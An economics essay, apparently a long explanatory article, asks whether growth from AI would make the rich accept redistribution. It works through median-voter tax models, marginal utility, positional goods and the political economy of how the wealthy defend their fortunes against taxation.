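# Do the rich accept redistribution when wealth grows? The historical record and the case of AI

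## The claim and how to test it

Redistribution means moving income or wealth from richer to poorer people. Governments do it mostly through taxes that pay for cash benefits and public services, and sometimes by owning companies or land on the public's behalf. The cost falls heavily on the elite, the small group whose wealth or office lets it shape or block policy. Today the elite are mostly the very rich and the people who control large firms. They can pay for lobbyists, lawyers and campaigns to keep what they have.

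Whether economic growth makes the rich less resistant to redistribution is an old question. Artificial intelligence has made it more pressing, because many people who forecast an AI boom expect both enormous growth and machines that do much of the work by which most people now earn a living. If both happen, the living standard of most households will depend on what the owners of the machines give up. Forecasters often assume that once there is enough for everyone, the owners will let the state tax much of the gain or will give it away themselves.

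Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accepted in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that whole classes of jobs would go, but he expected the world to get "so much richer so quickly" that societies could take up policies they had never been able to consider. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London, has collected similar visions. Elon Musk foresees a "universal high income" from the state, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind foresees an era of "radical abundance" with fairly distributed gains. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a "standard solution" to mass unemployment, in which governments adopt something like a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and superintelligent machines end scarcity soon afterwards. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do.) The blogger Scott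 Alexander made the most modest version of the hopeful case in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, suggesting that the world will perhaps be so rich that "even a tiny amount of redistribution", plus some charity, lets the poor live like kings.

Altman's essay gives no reason to expect the owners to go along. Hertz doubts that they will, arguing that people who have locked in their wealth "rarely volunteer to dilute themselves". Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in January 2026 for progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at the outsize profits of AI companies. His argument to billionaires relied on the prospect of a worse tax rather than on abundance. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* quoted him as saying that if they opposed a good tax they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

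### Three claims in one

The assumption combines three claims. The first is about preferences, that people mind redistribution less as they grow richer and so resist it less. The second is about outcomes, that societies that grow richer tax their rich more heavily. The third is about commitment, that people keep the promises to share that they made before they became wealthy. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and testing each requires different evidence.

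The claim about preferences depends on why people want money. A boom produces absolute abundance, meaning a rise in total wealth, whoever holds it. It need not change anyone's relative position, which is how much a person has compared with others. If every income rises tenfold, the richest household in town can still outbid its neighbours for the best house. As wealth grows, someone who wants money for comfort should care less about a tax, while someone who wants it for rank or political influence has as much to lose as before. Alexander expects some rivalry over "prestige goods" such as land on Earth to survive any amount of abundance, though he thinks inequality in such things is fairly harmless. To test the preference claim, researchers need to see whether people's views change when their own wealth does. Comparing rich people with poor people gives weaker evidence, because the kind of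 person who gets rich may have disliked taxes all along.

Outcomes are easier to observe than attitudes. The usual measure is the top marginal rate, the tax rate on the last dollar of the highest incomes. If a country taxes income above $1 million at 50 percent, a person who earns $1.2 million pays that rate only on the last $200,000. Exemptions can let the rich pay much less than the legal rate, but the rate still allows comparisons across countries and over long periods. It can also change when attitudes don't. A government at war may raise it sharply on people who hate paying, and it may fall in a country where many of the rich would say they ought to pay more.

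The commitment claim concerns the delay between making a promise and keeping it. A promise to give away future profits costs nothing when it is made but may cost billions when it falls due. If nobody can enforce the promise, whether it is kept depends on the interests of whoever holds the money by then. Economists call this the commitment problem. It also affects governments, since one parliament can enact a basic income and the next can cut it. In a scenario from Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, people without work live on such payments, "hoping the payments aren't reduced".

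Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, described critics' fear that basic income rests on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state goes on supporting citizens whose labour it no longer needs. They replied that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing. The comparison is imperfect because nearly everyone expects to grow old. Taxpayers who support pensions are supporting something they expect to use themselves, while the owner of a data centre has no such reason to fund people who will never work. Trammell and Ho also imagined a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which owners make yearly gifts to everybody else because other owners would stop cooperating with any who refused, but they knew of nobody who proposed relying on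 it.

### How AI could move income from workers to owners

Economists divide a country's output into the labour share, which goes to workers as pay, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of firms, machines, land and other assets. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the labour share of American businesses outside farming at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Pay can rise while the labour share falls. Over the year to that quarter, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent, so workers got a smaller share of a larger total. So far, the record low is only weak evidence about AI's effect. The share hovered around 63 percent through the late twentieth century and began its long decline in the early 2000s. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in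 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found that the latest drop follows the pattern of earlier business cycles.

AI could push the labour share much lower because it lets firms use computing power for work they now pay people to do. In Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and a person's pay settles at or below the cost of the computing needed to replicate their work. Average wages can then be higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with output, and the labour share tends to zero as computing power expands. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, arguing that owners' income can outgrow wages indefinitely if extra machines keep adding value however many there are. Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that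 this happens only under very specific conditions. He thought the capital share might climb to 60 or 70 percent, but for it to approach 100, machines must either replace people perfectly in every task or forever earn more than savers require, which fast progress makes harder by making older machines obsolete. Others doubt even the smaller rise. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* that competition will hold down AI firms' profits and that plumbers, nurses and many others will keep their jobs. Knowing more about how fast AI is improving may not settle the matter. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists and other experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), most of the disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do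 to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

### What voters would choose if elites could not interfere

We can better judge how much the elite matters if we know what a country would do without its interference. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) supplies the standard benchmark. In its model, the state taxes all earnings at one flat rate and pays the money back to everyone in equal amounts. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay in, so they want some tax, and the poorer they are, the higher the rate they want. People above the average want none. The vote is decided by the median voter, the person with as many people richer as poorer, who would join the richer half against any rate above their own favourite and the poorer half against any rate below it.

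What stops the median voter from taxing everything is that taxes shrink the total, because people work less when they keep less. Meltzer and Richard derived this from each person's choice between work and leisure. A simpler version, common in textbooks, assumes that the waste grows with the square of the tax rate. Call the rate *t*, the voter's income *y* and the average income *M*. The state collects *t* × *M* per person but loses (*t*²/2) × *M* along the way, so the voter ends up with:

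(1 − *t*) × *y* + (*t* − *t*²/2) × *M*

Raising the rate slightly costs the voter an amount proportional to *y* and brings in an amount proportional to (1 − *t*) × *M*. The voter wants to go on raising it until the two are equal, which happens at:

*t* = 1 − *y*/*M*

The median voter's preferred tax rate is one minus the ratio of median to mean income. Suppose the median income is 60,000 dollars and a few very high incomes raise the mean to 90,000. The preferred rate is then 1 − 60,000/90,000, or 33 percent. If a boom multiplies every income by ten, the ratio doesn't change, so the preferred rate is still 33 percent. In the last row of the table, the mean income doubles instead, but the median voter gets none of the increase.

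| | Median income | Mean income | Preferred rate | Payment to each person | Median voter's income after tax and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $60,000 | $90,000 | 33% | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| Every income rises tenfold | $600,000 | $900,000 | 33% | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| Mean doubles, median stays put | $60,000 | $180,000 | 67% | $80,000 | $100,000 |

Growth alone changes nothing about the rate in this model. A change in who gets the income changes it a lot.

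The second row partly supports the optimists. The tax rate stays the same but the payment is ten times as large, so a very rich society could make its poorest members comfortable without any new generosity from the rich. In this sense, a tiny amount of redistribution might be enough. But this depends on the old tax rate surviving the boom, and the rich would feel the tax much as before if they value rank. Before the boom, a person on 900,000 dollars earns fifteen times the median income, and the tax and payment reduce that to a little under ten times. Both ratios are the same after the tenfold rise.

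The claim also depends on taxes reaching the new income. Meltzer and Richard's model has no capital, only people who earn different wages. If AI shifts income to owners of capital while the state still taxes mainly wages, the revenue for transfers shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) showed formally that the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches one. They would first tax consumption and rents, which are returns beyond what investors needed in order to invest. The median voter in such an economy has good reason to want more redistribution, but the government may lack a tax that can fund it.

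Meltzer and Richard used their result to correct an older idea, Wagner's law. In one common reading, the law is that government is a luxury that nations buy more of as they get richer, which is close to the outcome claim. Tests of the law had given mixed results, and they thought this was because its proponents had left out relative income. In their own model, the level of income matters only through its effect on how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes and transfers. But most studies that compare countries have also failed to find what their model predicts, that more unequal democracies redistribute more. The influence of the rich is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between what the median voter should want and what governments do, but voters who expect to become rich themselves, or who care about other issues, could also produce it.

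The model can also describe a country where the elite decides, since Meltzer and Richard allowed the decisive person to be a dictator. Anyone who earns more than the average and cares only about their own income prefers a tax rate of zero, whether they earn $900,000 a year or $9 million. Such a person will share as wealth grows only if the growth changes what they want or something else forces them to.

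One view is that the rich become more willing to accept redistribution as they get richer, because each extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing. A second is that they resist redistribution to protect their rank and power, and economic growth gives them no reason to give those up. A third is that their wishes matter less than their circumstances, and that elites make lasting concessions only when they face a threat or get something they need in exchange.

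## The case that abundance makes the rich willing to share

The idea that plenty would end the struggle over who gets what is older than AI. In a New Yorker article about Silicon Valley's fondness for the word "abundance", John Cassidy noted that Karl Marx was one of the first people to use it in an economic sense. In 1875 Marx wrote that society could fully leave capitalism behind only once "all the springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly". But Marx expected the owners to have lost their property by then, so his prediction did not depend on their consent. People who now make the argument about AI expect the owners to keep most of their property and share anyway.

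### What Altman and Musk have said

Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) makes this case most fully. He expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour toward zero and to leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He also thought growth would make that change easier, because voters in a stagnant economy try to take money from each other, but with high growth everyone can win and "the dogfights can be far fewer".

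Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect a yearly tax and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land. He started from about $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, and assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax would reduce their value by 15 percent. A 2.5 percent tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

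Altman tried to limit what owners would lose. The company tax had to stay well below the rate at which companies grow, and the full rates would apply only after the economy had grown by half. He accepted that the tax would lower the value of shares and land at first, but he expected growth to make up the loss within a few years. He called the bargain "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one". He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. The amendment is in tension with what he wrote about dogfights, because if growth calmed the fight over money, owners would have little need of constitutional protection from voters.

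In *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Altman explained why he preferred giving people shares to giving them cash. People who get $3,000 will resent Jeff Bezos if Amazon's share price then jumps, he argued, while people who get an Amazon share will be pleased. This explains why the poor might tolerate the rich, but not why the rich would agree to hand over the shares. When the economist Anton Korinek asked what would make the plan politically feasible, Altman replied that he was too far out of his depth to guess. He also remarked that "the human desire for status is unlimited", a view shared by people who expect the rich to keep resisting redistribution.

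Altman has since become less confident about the politics. In *Three Observations* (2025) he wrote that greater equality does not seem "technologically determined" and may require new ideas. According to Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026), he told an infrastructure conference that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, that AI was changing it, and that "I don't think anyone knows what to do". He still favours ownership over cash. He told the podcaster Theo Von that he preferred "universal basic wealth" to basic income, according to Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund, with AI companies supplying part of the initial money.

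Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gave Fortune (2026) another reason to expect less resistance. Economists usually object to high taxes because such taxes reduce total output. Khosla asked why anyone would still worry about efficiency under "extreme abundance". His point has some force, since losing 5 percent of output matters much less to a society that already has more than it can use. But the rich may oppose a tax for reasons other than lost output.

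Elon Musk promises more than Altman, with less explanation. *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) reported that he was already talking about a "universal high income" in November 2023. In April 2026 he called for the federal government to pay it by cheque. When users of X asked how everyone could afford luxuries, he answered that anyone who wanted a penthouse could have one, because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Penthouses are a poor example, because a building has only one top floor. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he said at the White House in September 2026 that everyone in the world could have better medical care than he has now.

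Musk has not said who would pay. His April post predicted that output would grow much faster than the money supply and so prevent inflation, which suggests that the government could create the money instead of raising taxes. Karl Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, thought this possible but called the prediction "wishful thinking". Creating the money would only postpone the question of sharing, because if the cheques buy a large part of what the robots make, the robots' owners give up that part even without a formal tax.

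### The shrinking price of a floor

Most of the optimism rests on the fact that a fixed guarantee takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. Guaranteeing $5,000 a year to each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost $41.5 trillion, about a third of today's world output of roughly $120 trillion. The rich seem very unlikely to agree to that. If output grew tenfold and the guarantee stayed at $5,000, it would cost 3.5 percent of output. After a hundredfold rise, it would cost 0.35 percent. The net transfer would be smaller, because the well-off would be paying partly for their own $5,000.

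The last figure is close to what rich countries already give away. Members of the OECD's aid committee spent 0.33 percent of their combined national income on foreign aid in 2024. If they gave the same share in a world a hundred times richer, they would cover more than half the bill.

Zvi Mowshowitz made the same argument about taxes in *Dos Capital*. He wrote that if AI does all the work and humans remain in control, society will be so wealthy that "a very small tax regime" could keep everyone alive in unimaginable comfort. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a version without a tax, in which American billionaires give away 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. Their fortunes would have to double about 16 times before that 1 percent came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take nearly four centuries at 3 percent growth a year, but eight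 years if wealth doubled every six months. This version requires much less of the rich than Altman's does, because each of them can give without the others' agreement, whereas a tax has to pass despite opposition from most of them.

These calculations all assume a fixed floor while the economy grows. If the floor rises with average income, growth doesn't make it any cheaper relative to that income. The table compares a fixed floor, one that rises with average income, and an intermediate one that grows as the square root of output, so that it triples when output rises ninefold.

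| World output | Average output per person | Fixed floor | Floor that rises with the square root of output | Floor that keeps up with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $14,500 | $5,000 (35% of output) | $5,000 (35%) | $5,000 (35%) |
| Ten times today's | $145,000 | $5,000 (3.5%) | $15,800 (11%) | $50,000 (35%) |
| A hundred times today's | $1.45 million | $5,000 (0.35%) | $50,000 (3.5%) | $500,000 (35%) |

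Governments already use both kinds of floor. The United States adjusts its official poverty line only for inflation, while the European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of their country's median. There are practical reasons for a floor to rise. In the bottom row of the table, someone on $5,000 a year would have to compete for land and housing with people who on average have 290 times as much. Much of what people need to take part in society, like a phone or a car, also depends on what everyone else has.

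The cheap floor is also not the one Musk and Altman have been advertising. Trammell and Ho noted that a basic income set at a fixed percentage of an explosively growing economy would be better described as a "universal high income". That is the policy in the last column, and it costs the owners the same share of output however rich the world becomes.

Mowshowitz would answer that absolute living standards matter most. He would happily take a thousand times what he has now, plus an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He acknowledged that many people disagree and thought the best counterargument was that enough wealth soon turns into power.

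Economic growth makes it easier to reduce poverty but doesn't guarantee that a society will do so. American output per person has more than doubled since 1973, so lifting everyone above the fixed poverty line now takes a much smaller share of the country's income. Yet the official poverty rate was 11.1 percent in 1973 and 10.6 percent in 2024. The official measure counts only cash income before tax, so it misses food stamps and tax credits, which have grown a good deal. Foreign aid fell from about half a percent of donors' income in the early 1960s to a third of a percent today, while the donors grew much richer. Governments made these choices with the support of many voters who weren't rich, so the choices are weak evidence about what the rich want. But they are evidence against the assumption that a society keeps giving away the same share of its income as it grows richer.

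### What a tax costs someone who keeps getting richer

The second argument rests on diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to its owner than the last. A tenth of a small income may pay the heating bill, whereas a tenth of a billion dollars pays for nothing its owner would notice. But a percentage tax also takes more dollars as wealth grows, so it hurts less only if the value of each dollar falls faster than the number of dollars taken rises.

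Economists often describe the wellbeing that a person gets from wealth *W* with this formula:

*u*(*W*) = *W*^(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η*)

The curvature, *η* (eta), measures how quickly extra dollars lose their value. An extra dollar is worth 1/*W*^*η*, so to someone twice as rich it is worth a quarter as much if *η* is 2 and about 70 percent as much if *η* is 0.5. At *η* = 1 the utility formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm ln(*W*) replaces it.

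A tax at rate *t* leaves the person with (1 − *t*) × *W*. The loss of wellbeing is the difference between *u* before the tax and *u* after it:

*u*(*W*) − *u*((1 − *t*)*W*) = *W*^(1 − *η*) × [1 − (1 − *t*)^(1 − *η*)] / (1 − *η*)

Wealth appears only in the first factor, *W*^(1 − *η*), which shrinks as wealth grows if *η* is above 1 and grows if *η* is below 1. The table shows how the loss from the same tax rate changes, with today's loss set at 1.

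| Curvature | Loss of wellbeing from a tax at rate *t* | Loss after wealth rises tenfold | Loss after wealth rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *η* = 0.5 | 2√*W* × (1 − √(1 − *t*)) | 3.2 | 10 |
| *η* = 1 | −ln(1 − *t*) | 1 | 1 |
| *η* = 1.26 | [(1 − *t*)^(−0.26) − 1] / (0.26 × *W*^0.26) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| *η* = 2 | *t* / ((1 − *t*) × *W*) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Marginal utility diminishes whenever *η* is above 0, but the rich mind a percentage tax less as they get richer only if *η* is above 1.

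Most estimates are between 1 and 1.5. The 1.26 in the table comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008), which compared people's incomes with their self-rated happiness in surveys covering more than 50 countries. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) estimated a value of about 1 from how much people change their working hours when their pay changes, and ruled out anything much above 2. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists who study long-term public investment, and their average answer was 1.35 and the median was 1. So the condition probably holds, but not by much. At 1.26, a person whose fortune has grown a hundredfold still minds the tax almost a third as much as before.

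These estimates provide little evidence about billionaires, because few billionaires answer happiness surveys or work for an hourly wage. Carroll (2000) found in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that the wealthiest American households keep accumulating wealth when a standard model predicts they would be spending it. He suggested that they want wealth for its own sake, or for something it brings besides consumption, and that this desire fades more slowly than the desire to consume as they get richer. If he is right, the *η* that matters for a tax on a large fortune may be lower than the *η* measured in ordinary households, and could be below 1.

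The argument that the rich will share when it doesn't reduce their comfort can also be tested now. Billionaires already have the abundance that everyone else is supposed to reach, and a 2 percent tax on a billion dollars doesn't change how well its owner eats, sleeps or travels. If they still fight such taxes, they must be protecting something other than comfort, and more wealth of the same kind would not obviously change their minds.

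The optimists' case is stronger if the tax pays for a fixed floor. A taxpayer's bill then stays at *D* dollars while their wealth *W* grows, and the loss is about *D*/*W*^*η*, which falls for any *η* above 0. Even at *η* = 0.5, a tenfold rise in wealth cuts the loss by about two-thirds. The two arguments therefore support each other only as long as the floor stays fixed.

Slight benevolence could be enough to make the rich share, even without indifference. Imagine a rich person who values a stranger's wellbeing at one thousandth of their own. If *η* is 1, they will want to give money to anybody who has less than a thousandth of their wealth. With a billion dollars, that means anyone with less than a million. Today their money would run out long before they reached all of those people, but abundance would largely remove that obstacle. Abundance doesn't make people value strangers more, though,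 and someone who places no value on strangers' wellbeing will not share at any level of wealth.

A person who hardly notices a tax may still pay to defeat it. Suppose the tax would cost someone $20 million a year and their share of a campaign against it would cost $5 million. If growth makes every dollar matter less to them, both amounts matter less in the same proportion, and the campaign is as good a bargain as before. If their fortune grows tenfold, the tax bill rises to $200 million, and a $5 million campaign becomes a much better bargain. Diminishing marginal utility therefore weakens resistance only if fighting the tax has drawbacks besides the expense, such as lost time, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

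### Friedman on growth and generosity

Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, made a broader argument in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). Friedman thought that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with those around them, and that success on one comparison makes them care less about the other. When most families live better than they used to, they feel less threatened by other people's gains and become more tolerant and more willing to help the poor. When living standards stall, people can feel successful only through their rank, so they defend it. Altman's remark about dogfights is a short version of the same theory.

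Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. In the United States, he linked the hard years of the 1880s and early 1890s with hostility to immigrants and the spread of racial segregation, and the growth that followed with Progressive Era reforms, including the federal income tax. He linked the long boom after the Second World War with civil rights laws and public health insurance for the old and the poor, and the stagnation after 1973 with a backlash against immigrants and welfare. He found similar patterns in Britain, France and Germany.

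The Great Depression is one very large exception to the pattern, and Friedman treated it as such. When the American economy collapsed, the country created Social Security and expanded the rights of workers, its largest step toward redistribution up to then. Altman chose the same precedent in 2021, recalling that Franklin Roosevelt had enacted a safety net that nobody would have thought possible five years earlier, though Roosevelt did so without waiting for abundance.

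The historical evidence has other limits. It covers only a handful of long periods in a few countries, too few to separate the effects of growth from those of wars, labour movements and other events. Much of what Friedman counted as moral progress, such as tolerance and civil rights, also cost the rich little money.

The main objection is that Friedman's theory is about the majority. By growth he meant a rising standard of living for "the clear majority of citizens", and the people whose attitudes improved were ordinary voters who had stopped worrying about falling behind. He did not show that the very rich become more generous as their own fortunes grow. An AI boom could easily fail to produce growth in his sense, since total output could rise sharply while most people's pay stagnated and the gains went to owners. His theory would then predict more resentment and less tolerance.

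Cheaper goods could still support the optimistic view. Altman imagined housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades, which would raise living standards even if wages never rose. That would satisfy Friedman's condition for people who still had wages or savings. People who had lost their jobs and had no savings would need transfers first, so for them redistribution would have to come before the goodwill that is supposed to produce it.

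## The case that the rich defend their rank and power

Friedman and Altman expected growth to calm the fight over who gets what. Fred Hirsch, a British economist and former financial editor of The Economist, thought that in rich countries growth would eventually make the fight worse. He argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. However rich a country becomes, it has only one president, and only so many houses can overlook the same bay.

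### What growth cannot multiply

Hirsch called such things positional goods. He never defined the term neatly, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructed his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality. Nature or history limits the supply of some, such as coastline or paintings by Old Masters. Other people can also limit supply, since a beach doesn't stay undiscovered once everybody can afford to fly there.

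The supply of positional goods, such as the best land, can't grow, so what people get depends on how they rank against others who want the same thing. The best land goes to the highest bidders, however rich everyone becomes. Hirsch argues that growth brings harmony while it is meeting the need for food, clothing and shelter, because one family's new stove takes nothing from another family. Once most people have these things, they turn to positional goods, where one person's gain is largely another's loss, and the conflict over distribution returns.

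A rich person can have a practical reason to defend their relative wealth even if they don't care what anybody thinks of them. Someone who wants a house by the sea because they like to swim, for example, still has to outbid everyone else who wants it.

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, uses the term slightly differently, for goods that people judge largely by comparison. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes two imaginary choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses than a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most say they would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Rank seems to matter much more for houses than for holidays.

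Critics think that both men underrated growth. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, drew on Joseph Schumpeter's view that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities. This has happened with cars and air travel, and AI may do the same for private tutors. How far it can go depends on substitutes. If a perfect copy of a painting pleases people as much as the original, the original's scarcity no longer matters. It is hard to imagine a substitute for political office or control of a large company, the positional goods that matter most for redistribution.

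### Adding rank to the formula

The earlier formula for wellbeing included only a person's own wealth, *W*. To allow for rank, we can add a second term:

*U* = *W*^(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η*) + *β* × ln(*W* / *A*)

Here *A* is the average wealth of the people someone compares themselves with, and *β* (beta) is how much that person cares about the comparison. If everyone becomes ten times richer, *W*/*A* stays the same, so the second term doesn't change.

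Suppose the government taxes this person at rate *t* and gives the money to others in the same society, so that *A* stays the same. The second term falls by −*β* × ln(1 − *t*), which is about 0.105 × *β* for a 10 percent tax at any level of wealth. The loss of comfort, which comes from the first term, shrinks as wealth grows if *η* is above 1.

The table uses the earlier estimate of 1.26 for *η* and sets today's total loss at 100, with an assumed 80 from lost comfort and 20 from lost rank. This split corresponds to a *β* of about a quarter if today's wealth is one unit.

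| Everyone's wealth | Loss of comfort | Loss of rank | Total loss | Rank's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Ten times today's | 44 | 20 | 64 | 31% |
| A hundred times today's | 24 | 20 | 44 | 45% |
| A thousand times today's | 13 | 20 | 33 | 60% |

Abundance still reduces the objection to the tax, but never below 20. The logarithm isn't essential, because whenever status depends only on the ratio *W*/*A*, growth that raises everyone's wealth in the same proportion leaves the loss of status unchanged.

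The 80 and 20 are invented, and nobody has measured *β* for billionaires. But billionaires already live in abundance, so they are probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, and an AI boom would do little to reduce their objection to a tax.

### Whom the rich compare themselves with

The result depends heavily on who is included in *A*. If a woman has $2 billion in a country where average wealth is $500,000, a 10 percent tax cuts her wealth from 4,000 times the average to 3,600 times, so she loses status if she compares herself with everyone. But if she compares herself only with other billionaires, who have $1 billion on average and pay the same tax, she loses no status, because her $1.8 billion after the tax is still twice their average of $0.9 billion.

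Frank used this second version to argue for taxing the rich. In *The Mother of All Cognitive Illusions*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from a 2020 book, he argued that rich people fear losing life's "special extras", such as a penthouse overlooking Central Park. They have to outbid one another for the penthouse, so if they all pay more tax, the price falls and "the same penthouses end up in the same hands as before". Foreign buyers would gain an advantage, which Frank would cancel with a levy on purchases by non-residents.

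In *Paying for Expanded Care Provision*, Frank (2025) favored a tax on spending. Each family would report its income and subtract its savings and a large standard deduction. The tax rate on the remainder would start low and rise steeply. He expected the rich to build smaller mansions and be no less happy with them, because everyone else's mansions would shrink too.

Some evidence suggests that people compare themselves mainly with those close to them. In research that Frank cited, people were less happy when their neighbours earned more, and women whose husbands earned less than their sisters' husbands were 16 to 25 percent more likely than other women to look for a paid job. If billionaires behave the same way, their main rivals are other billionaires, and a tax that falls evenly on all of them should hardly bother them.

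But most of the rich do resist such taxes, as Frank acknowledged. He thought they resist because they misjudge how a tax increase would affect them. Top tax rates have mostly fallen since the Second World War, so few rich people can remember a large increase. They imagine one by thinking of other times when they lost money, such as a divorce or a house fire. Those events made them poorer while their rivals stayed rich, whereas a tax increase would make their rivals poorer too.

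In a 2007 critique for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, David Henderson proposed letting only high earners vote on whether to raise their own taxes. He reasoned that if Frank were right about what they care about, they would vote yes by a huge margin, but he predicted "flaming defeat". A defeat wouldn't settle the argument, because people suffering from Frank's illusion would also vote no. Mistaken or not, the rich would fight the tax. If they are mistaken, getting richer would not correct the mistake, though living under a high tax for some years might.

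Henderson also doubted that people want things mainly to outdo others. At 14, in rural Canada, he longed for a Ford Mustang he had seen only in magazine advertisements. If the rich want things mainly for their own sake, *β* is small and the optimists' argument is stronger, because each additional car should give its owner less pleasure.

Frank's argument also depends on the tax falling evenly on all rivals. Steeper rates at the top preserve everyone's rank but narrow the gaps. A tax that starts at $1 billion lets someone with $990 million catch up with the person just above the line. A tax on spending would leave most of a great fortune untaxed, because its owner saves most of the income. An AI company owner who invested all profits in new data centres would owe nothing on them until they spent them on themselves. Such a tax might meet little resistance because it would limit the owner's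 luxuries without reducing their power.

### Why the middle class may side with the rich

The middle class also has a rank to protect, and *Social Limits to Redistribution* (Corneo and Grüner, 1996) uses this to explain why voters in democracies don't demand more redistribution. Much of what people want from others, such as friendship, respect or a good marriage, isn't for sale. When people choose whom to mix with, they judge one another partly by signs of wealth. Redistribution gives the middle class money, but it also makes the poor look more like the middle class, which increases competition for company and esteem. In some circumstances, middle-class voters will therefore join the rich in supporting low taxes.

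In the earlier example, the 33 percent tax and equal payment to everyone raise the median voter's income from $60,000 to $65,000 and a poorer neighbour's from $30,000 to $45,000. The voter is richer, but now has only 1.4 times the neighbour's income instead of twice. A voter who cares enough about that lead will choose a lower rate. If every income rose tenfold, the voter would face the same choice.

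Corneo and Grüner later tested this theory on a large international survey in *Individual Preferences for Political Redistribution*. They found that social rivalry helped shape people's views on redistribution, along with self-interest and ideas about what is good for society. But the theory may fit an AI boom badly, because if machines take over most middle-class jobs, the middle class will have little lead left to defend.

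### How the rich defend their wealth

Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, argues that the rich are united politically by wealth defence, meaning the money they spend on politics, law and advice to keep their wealth. He makes this argument in the book *Oligarchy* and in The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011). Rich people disagree about abortion or immigration as much as anyone, but they all have a fortune to protect. Each can also act alone, whereas ordinary citizens have to organise tens of thousands of people to match one rich person's resources.

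Winters's best historical example is the American income tax. The government raised the top rate from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. By 1921, people with incomes above $1 million were filing tax returns at a tenth of the 1916 rate. The merely affluent, who couldn't afford the same legal fight, filed more returns than before. Congress cut taxes in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and the top rate fell to 25 percent. Winters calls the drop in returns from the rich a tax strike. Part of the drop probably had other causes, since 1921 was a year of deep recession and the rich could legally move money into tax-exempt bonds.

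The economics of such fights favours the very rich. As the earlier example of the $5 million campaign showed, fighting a tax becomes a better bargain as the fortune at stake grows. Past a certain size, one person can profitably pay for a whole campaign. Suppose that a $50 million campaign lowers the chance of a 2 percent wealth tax by ten percentage points. For one person paying the whole cost, it is worthwhile if

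*p* × *t* × *W* > *C*

where *p* is the change in the odds, *t* the tax rate, *W* the fortune and *C* the cost of the campaign.

| Fortune | Tax bill at 2% | Expected saving from the campaign | Net result of paying for it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million | −$48 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $20 million | −$30 million |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | +$150 million |
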